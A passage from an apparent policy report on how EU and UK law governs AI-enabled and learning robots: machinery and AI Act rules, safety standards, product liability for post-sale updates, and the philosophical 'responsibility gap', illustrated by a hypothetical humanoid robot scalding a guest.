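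Instead, the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, training data, documentation, logs, human oversight, accuracy and security. They must also cover quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. Until standards for AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, makers can use those written for the AI Act.

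Supporters say the change removes duplication. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational-risk organisation EUROGIP, explains that a maker should no longer need separate assessments for an AI safety component and the complete machine. EUROGIP says the aim is to reorganise the duties, not remove them, but notes that the result depends on what the Commission writes.

In an article for Social Europe, the European Trade Union Confederation objects to the change. It argues that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication, and that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. It describes a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a worker and leaves no record of why. It also fears a two-year gap in protection.

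The gap is smaller than it sounds, because the same 2026 law postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for products to 2 August 2028, a year later than originally scheduled. Those rules would therefore not have protected these workers any sooner. The unions have a stronger case about records. If the forklift's brake is self-evolving, the Machinery Regulation will require data on its decisions, but only for the authorities, so a workers' safety representative might never see the data.

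The unions also worried that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude AI brakes. The final text covers any component meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and any whose failure endangers people. A collision brake meets both tests, so a maker could not easily avoid the rules by calling it a convenience feature.

Two of the AI Act's rules that matter for supervision are missing from the list that the Commission must carry over. One requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign its oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. This duty could disappear for machinery because the Machinery Regulation mainly binds makers and sellers, although general workplace safety law still applies to employers.

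The other missing rule concerns systems that keep learning. Under the AI Act, a substantial change requires a new assessment unless the maker planned and documented it in advance. The Machinery Regulation's rule covers only changes that the maker did not foresee or plan and that require certain new protective measures. It will therefore rarely cover a maker's own update, even one that changes the robot's behaviour considerably. The maker still has to ensure that the robot complies.

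After the 2026 change, the AI Act's high-risk rules still apply directly to radio equipment. A home humanoid that falls outside the Machinery Regulation because it counts as a household appliance with Wi-Fi could therefore have to meet the high-risk rules from August 2028, if its safety depends on AI and the radio rules require a third-party check.

### Standards for learning and humanoid robots

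Standards turn general legal duties into tests that an engineer can carry out. ISO 13482 is the main standard for robots that work close to people outside factories. *Embodied AI* (2025) refers to a 2025 edition for service robots, while *ARC-2* (November 2026) still lists the 2014 edition for personal care robots. A maker should check with ISO which edition is current before relying on either. In 2025, ISO published new versions of ISO 10218-1 and 10218-2, its main standards for industrial robots. That year, an ISO group was also working on ISO 25785-1, which would cover robots that need active control to stay upright, including walking humanoids.

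Guidance on robots that learn is less developed. IBF Solutions lists a 2021 technical report on machine learning in machinery, ISO/TR 22100-5, whose contents also appear in a draft of the general standard on risk assessment, EN ISO 12100. A 2024 report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, covers AI in safety functions. Technical reports provide information rather than requirements, so following them does not prove that a learning robot is safe.

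The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises makers not to wait for official standards. Makers still have to assess risks using current technical standards, and should consider the latest science to avoid liability.

### Product liability when a robot changes after sale

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

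The Directive treats software as a product. When deciding whether a robot was defective, a court must consider the effect of the robot's ability to keep learning after sale. According to the Directive's introductory text, a maker that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

Makers can usually defend themselves by showing that a defect probably did not exist when they sold the product. This defence fails if the defect comes from software or updates under the maker's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A maker can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Its own failure to discover the defect is not enough, and countries may restrict this defence.

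Courts can order a maker to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume the product was defective if the maker refuses. They must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A maker that lets a robot learn to exceed a required limit would therefore have difficulty defending itself against a claim.

The United Kingdom still uses the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which follows the EU's older rules. The Act also imposes liability without fault, but it defines products as goods or electricity, so it is unclear whether it covers software supplied separately. A maker can defend itself by showing that the defect did not exist when it supplied the product. If a later update caused the defect, the injured person may have to prove negligence instead. The Law Commission of England and Wales began reviewing these rules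 in 2025.

### Do learning machines leave a responsibility gap?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody can justly take the blame for some of the harm that learning machines cause. Marino and Tamburrini set out his argument in steps:

1. The programmers, makers and users of a learning robot may be unable to predict what it will do in normal use, and so cannot choose their own actions on that basis.
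2. None of them therefore has full control over the chain of events that leads from building and using the robot to the harm.
3. A person is responsible for something only if they have control over it.
4. The programmers, makers and users are therefore not responsible. Nobody else is either, which leaves a "responsibility gap" that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

By control, Matthias meant that a person knows the relevant facts, can decide freely and has suitable alternatives to choose from.

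Marino and Tamburrini agree that makers may be unable to predict a robot's behaviour, but deny that all responsibility requires control. They accept that a lack of control may leave nobody morally to blame, but the law has long dealt with harm that has no clear culprit. Parents can be liable for damage their children do, pet owners for their animals, and factory owners for their workers. Producers often have an even weaker causal connection to the harm, but they are liable on the principle that whoever expects to profit should also bear the costs. For learning robots, society has to decide which kinds of damage it will tolerate and who should pay for them.

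The comparison with parents is weaker than the one with producers. In the paper's example, parents are liable when they fail to educate or watch their children properly, so they are liable for not using control they had. Robots also differ from pets because a maker can send an update after the sale, while a breeder cannot change a sold dog's behaviour overnight. Makers of learning robots may therefore have more control than the comparison with pets suggests.

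Matthias's argument also has a problem that does not depend on the law. Step 2 is that no one has full control, but step 3 requires only control. People rarely have full control over anything. A driver cannot control ice on the road, but can still be to blame for driving too fast on it.

### A scalded visitor

Suppose the owner of a home humanoid teaches it to clear away cups as soon as guests put them down. The arm moves slowly, so for two months guests have time to take back unfinished drinks. The maker then sends an update that makes the arm faster. It tested the update on chores in which nobody reaches for the same object as the robot. The next evening, a visitor puts down her tea and reaches for it again just as the robot takes it. The tea scalds her hand, an injury caused by the combination of the habit the owner taught and the maker's update.

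Matthias's first step holds for this accident, because the maker did not know about the habit and the owner did not know how the update would affect it. But the maker knew that owners teach their robots habits, and it could have tested the update with common ones, slowed the arm near people's hands or asked owners to check what they had taught. The owner knew that guests drink hot tea and could have taught the robot to take only empty cups. Both had enough control to make such an accident less likely, so both may deserve some blame. The maker probably deserves more, because it changed a robot that had been working safely and was better placed to test the change.

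In an EU country, the visitor could claim against the maker if the robot went on sale after 9 December 2026. She would argue that people are entitled to expect a robot not to grab a hot drink that someone is reaching for. The maker could not escape liability by showing that the robot was safe when sold, because the maker's own update caused the defect. The owner's part in the accident would not reduce what the maker owes the visitor, although the maker might be able to recover some of that from the owner.

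She would still need evidence of what the robot had learned and what the update changed. The records that the Machinery Regulation requires are for the authorities, and the Regulation may not cover a home robot. She could ask the court to order disclosure, but a maker has to disclose only the evidence it has. If the maker recorded little, she would have to rely on a rule that lets a court presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is at least likely.

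A claim against the owner would depend on national law. In 2022, the Commission proposed common EU rules for claims about careless use of AI, but it withdrew them in 2025. In many countries, the visitor would have to show that the owner had been careless. In France, people are generally liable for harm done by things in their keeping, even without fault, a rule close to the one for pet owners.

In the United Kingdom, the maker could argue that the robot had no defect when it was sold. The visitor could reply that a robot is defective from the start if an ordinary update can make it dangerous, but whether a court would agree is uncertain.

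Suppose everyone had been careful. The maker tested the update with hundreds of common habits and kept the arm slow near people, and the owner taught the robot to take only empty cups, but it still scalded the visitor through a combination of events that nobody had reason to expect. Matthias would then be right that nobody deserves blame. The visitor might receive no compensation from the maker, because a product can injure someone without being defective. In a country that requires proof of fault, she would probably receive none from the owner either. Marino and Tamburrini are right that a legal system can make someone pay without finding anyone to blame, but in a case like this, lawmakers would first have to decide who should pay.
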